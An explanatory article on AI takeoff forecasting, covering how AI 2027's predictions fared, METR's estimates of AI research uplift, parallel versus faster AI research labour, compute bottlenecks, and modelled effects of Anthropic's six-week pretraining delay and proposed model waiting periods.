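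The result is sensitive to today's uplift, which is hard to measure. Staff at Anthropic reported a fourfold uplift in April, while METR had found 1.04 to 1.2 in a study and thought those figures were too low. The same calculation gives 33 months if it starts from 1.2.

The August version also simulates training runs, because a better algorithm cannot improve a model until someone trains one with it. These runs add a serial step to each round of improvement and make very fast takeoffs less likely.

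### When the forecast met the evidence

*AI 2027* made enough numerical predictions for its developers to grade them. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put progress during 2025 at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. The original figure depended on what they averaged, since averaging individual predictions instead of categories gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

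The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. Progress on research uplift, which drives the scenario's later events, was only 17% of the predicted amount. A reply on the blog pointed out that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's figure. The AI Futures Project partly explained the 17% by saying that it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began, so the starting point was wrong as well as the growth.

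In November, the comparison reversed. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Applying the 80% to the logarithm gives 2^0.8, or about 1.7, which would put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. METR's central estimate of about 2 is also the factor in Anthropic's own threshold, but METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3.

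The 1.7 refers to overall progress, so it implies a much larger increase in research labour. If compute again supplies half of normal progress, and the speed of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, then algorithmic progress must be 2.4 times as fast, which takes 5.8 times the labour.

Before METR's estimate, even the group's most aggressive assumptions gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November. All the forecasters then moved their expected date for AI that can replace every human AI researcher to 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. The new forecast reflects the recent evidence, but it depends heavily on one uncertain estimate for one company.

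### A thousand copies or a thousandfold speed-up

A company can increase its AI research labour by running more copies of a model or by running the same copies faster. A common formula for the first case is

research output per day ∝ L^λ,

where L is the number of researchers working in parallel at a fixed speed. λ is normally below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to wait for each other's results. Forethought, a research organisation, calls this the "stepping on toes effect".

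With λ = 0.5, 100 equally skilled copies produce 10 times as much as one. A single copy running 100 times faster can produce up to 100 times as much, because each result is ready for the next step 100 times sooner. The gap widens with scale. A thousand teams at human speed would produce about 32 times as much as one team, but one team at a thousand times human speed could produce up to 1,000 times as much.

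Counting in instance-hours can reverse a comparison between AI systems because it ignores how fast each copy runs. In one day, a hundred copies use 2,400 instance-hours, while one copy running a hundred times as fast does the same amount of thinking in 24.

Estimates of λ vary widely. The AI Futures Project's model uses about 0.5, while the developer of a rival model suggested between 0.1 and 0.3 in an online exchange with the group.

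| λ | Output of 100 copies | Copies needed to double output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6× | 1,024 |
| 0.3 | 4× | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10× | 4 |
| 1 (no losses) | 100× | 2 |

These values are largely judgments. The square-root speed-up for learners that compare results only once happens to match λ = 0.5, but that result applies to a simple problem of choosing among options. A single λ may also be wrong for very large numbers of copies, just as the benefit of adding copies to a training run falls sharply beyond the critical batch size.

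A lower λ can change whether a forecast shows progress accelerating or slowing down, as well as the forecast's date. Forethought models what happens once AI can do all AI research, using r for the returns to that research. If r is above 1, each software improvement speeds up the next one enough for progress to accelerate without more chips, and if r is below 1, progress slows down. The value of r depends on λ and on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In the standard version of the model, r is proportional to λ, so lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.3 would reduce an r of 1.5 to 0.9.

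### Do experiments set the pace?

A research team that works 100 times as fast makes progress 100 times as fast only if its experiments speed up equally. If half of a ten-day research cycle is a training run that doesn't get faster, the team only about doubles its rate of progress. More chips might allow more runs at once, but they can't always shorten each run.

Forecasters disagree about how tight this limit is. In Whitfill and colleagues' main model, which is at one extreme, extra labour has no effect on algorithmic progress, so AI cannot start a rapid cycle of self-improvement through software alone. The AI Futures Project treats labour and experimental compute as partial substitutes. Its developers' 90% interval for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research ran from 2 times to 201 times.

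Researchers could work around a shortage of experimental compute in several ways. Those with better research taste learn more from each experiment, which is why the AI Futures Project expects taste, rather than coding, to drive any fast takeoff. Researchers with abundant AI labour could also choose projects that need more thought and fewer chips. A company could also move chips from serving customers to research, but only as many as it has serving customers.

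These arguments make the strict compute limit doubtful, but they don't show that labour alone can sustain a large acceleration. A useful experiment would give similar research teams different amounts of AI labour while holding their chips constant, then vary the chips while holding the labour constant. Without such evidence, forecasters can get either a modest or an explosive speed-up from plausible assumptions.

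### A six-week delay that lasts two or three days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

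In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The main reason is that research continues, so when the run starts in January, Anthropic can use the algorithms its researchers discovered in the meantime. The model will arrive later than planned, but it should be better than the one Anthropic would have trained in November. If it is as good as a model begun in January would have been without the delay, the company is roughly back on its original path.

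Anthropic loses the new model's help with research during the gap. Suppose this model would make research 6% faster than the existing one does. In six weeks without it, Anthropic would lose 42 × 0.06, or about 2.5 days of progress. The loss would be larger if the new model were a much better researcher, or if Anthropic had also stopped its experiments.

The estimate therefore depends on the existing models being nearly as useful for research as the delayed one. How much progress needs new pretraining also matters. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, delaying pretraining leaves the most important route to progress open.

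The delay in a particular case can also be larger than the median. If the postponed model would have been the first to cross a dangerous threshold, and no other model could cross it in the meantime, the crossing could come several weeks later. But if a competitor crosses it first, Anthropic's delay may not change the date at all.

A shorter wait can have a larger effect if a company applies it to every model. Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research, and Amodei proposes a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) separately ran the AI Futures Project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence.

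| Measure | Milestone | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
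| 60- to 90-day wait for every model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day wait for every model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The waiting periods have a larger effect because researchers are always working with an older model. As progress speeds up, a model that is 60 days old falls further behind the newest one, so the delay to later milestones can be longer than the wait. Even so, Gould and Bostock find the delay modest, because the best model already in use is only slightly behind. In the figures for waits of 60 to 90 days, Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

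All these estimates come from versions of the model that did not predict the acceleration METR reported in November, so the difference between two days and five means little. The gap between six weeks and a few days is more believable because it follows from letting research continue.

A longer ban on pretraining would have the same problem. Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang, a stock of improvements that a company has found but not yet used. If algorithms became three times as efficient during a one-year ban, the first training run afterwards could use the whole gain. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit algorithmic research as well, and Lifland favours capping the compute companies may use for AI research and development.

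Amodei's six weeks and Lifland's two or three days are compatible, because the first is a delay to a training run and the second is a delay in reaching a level of ability. For a competitor trying to release a better product first, six weeks can be a large part of Anthropic's lead. Anthropic's security team also gets six weeks to prepare before there are new model weights to steal. Researchers who need to solve alignment before AI reaches a dangerous level gain only the two or three days.
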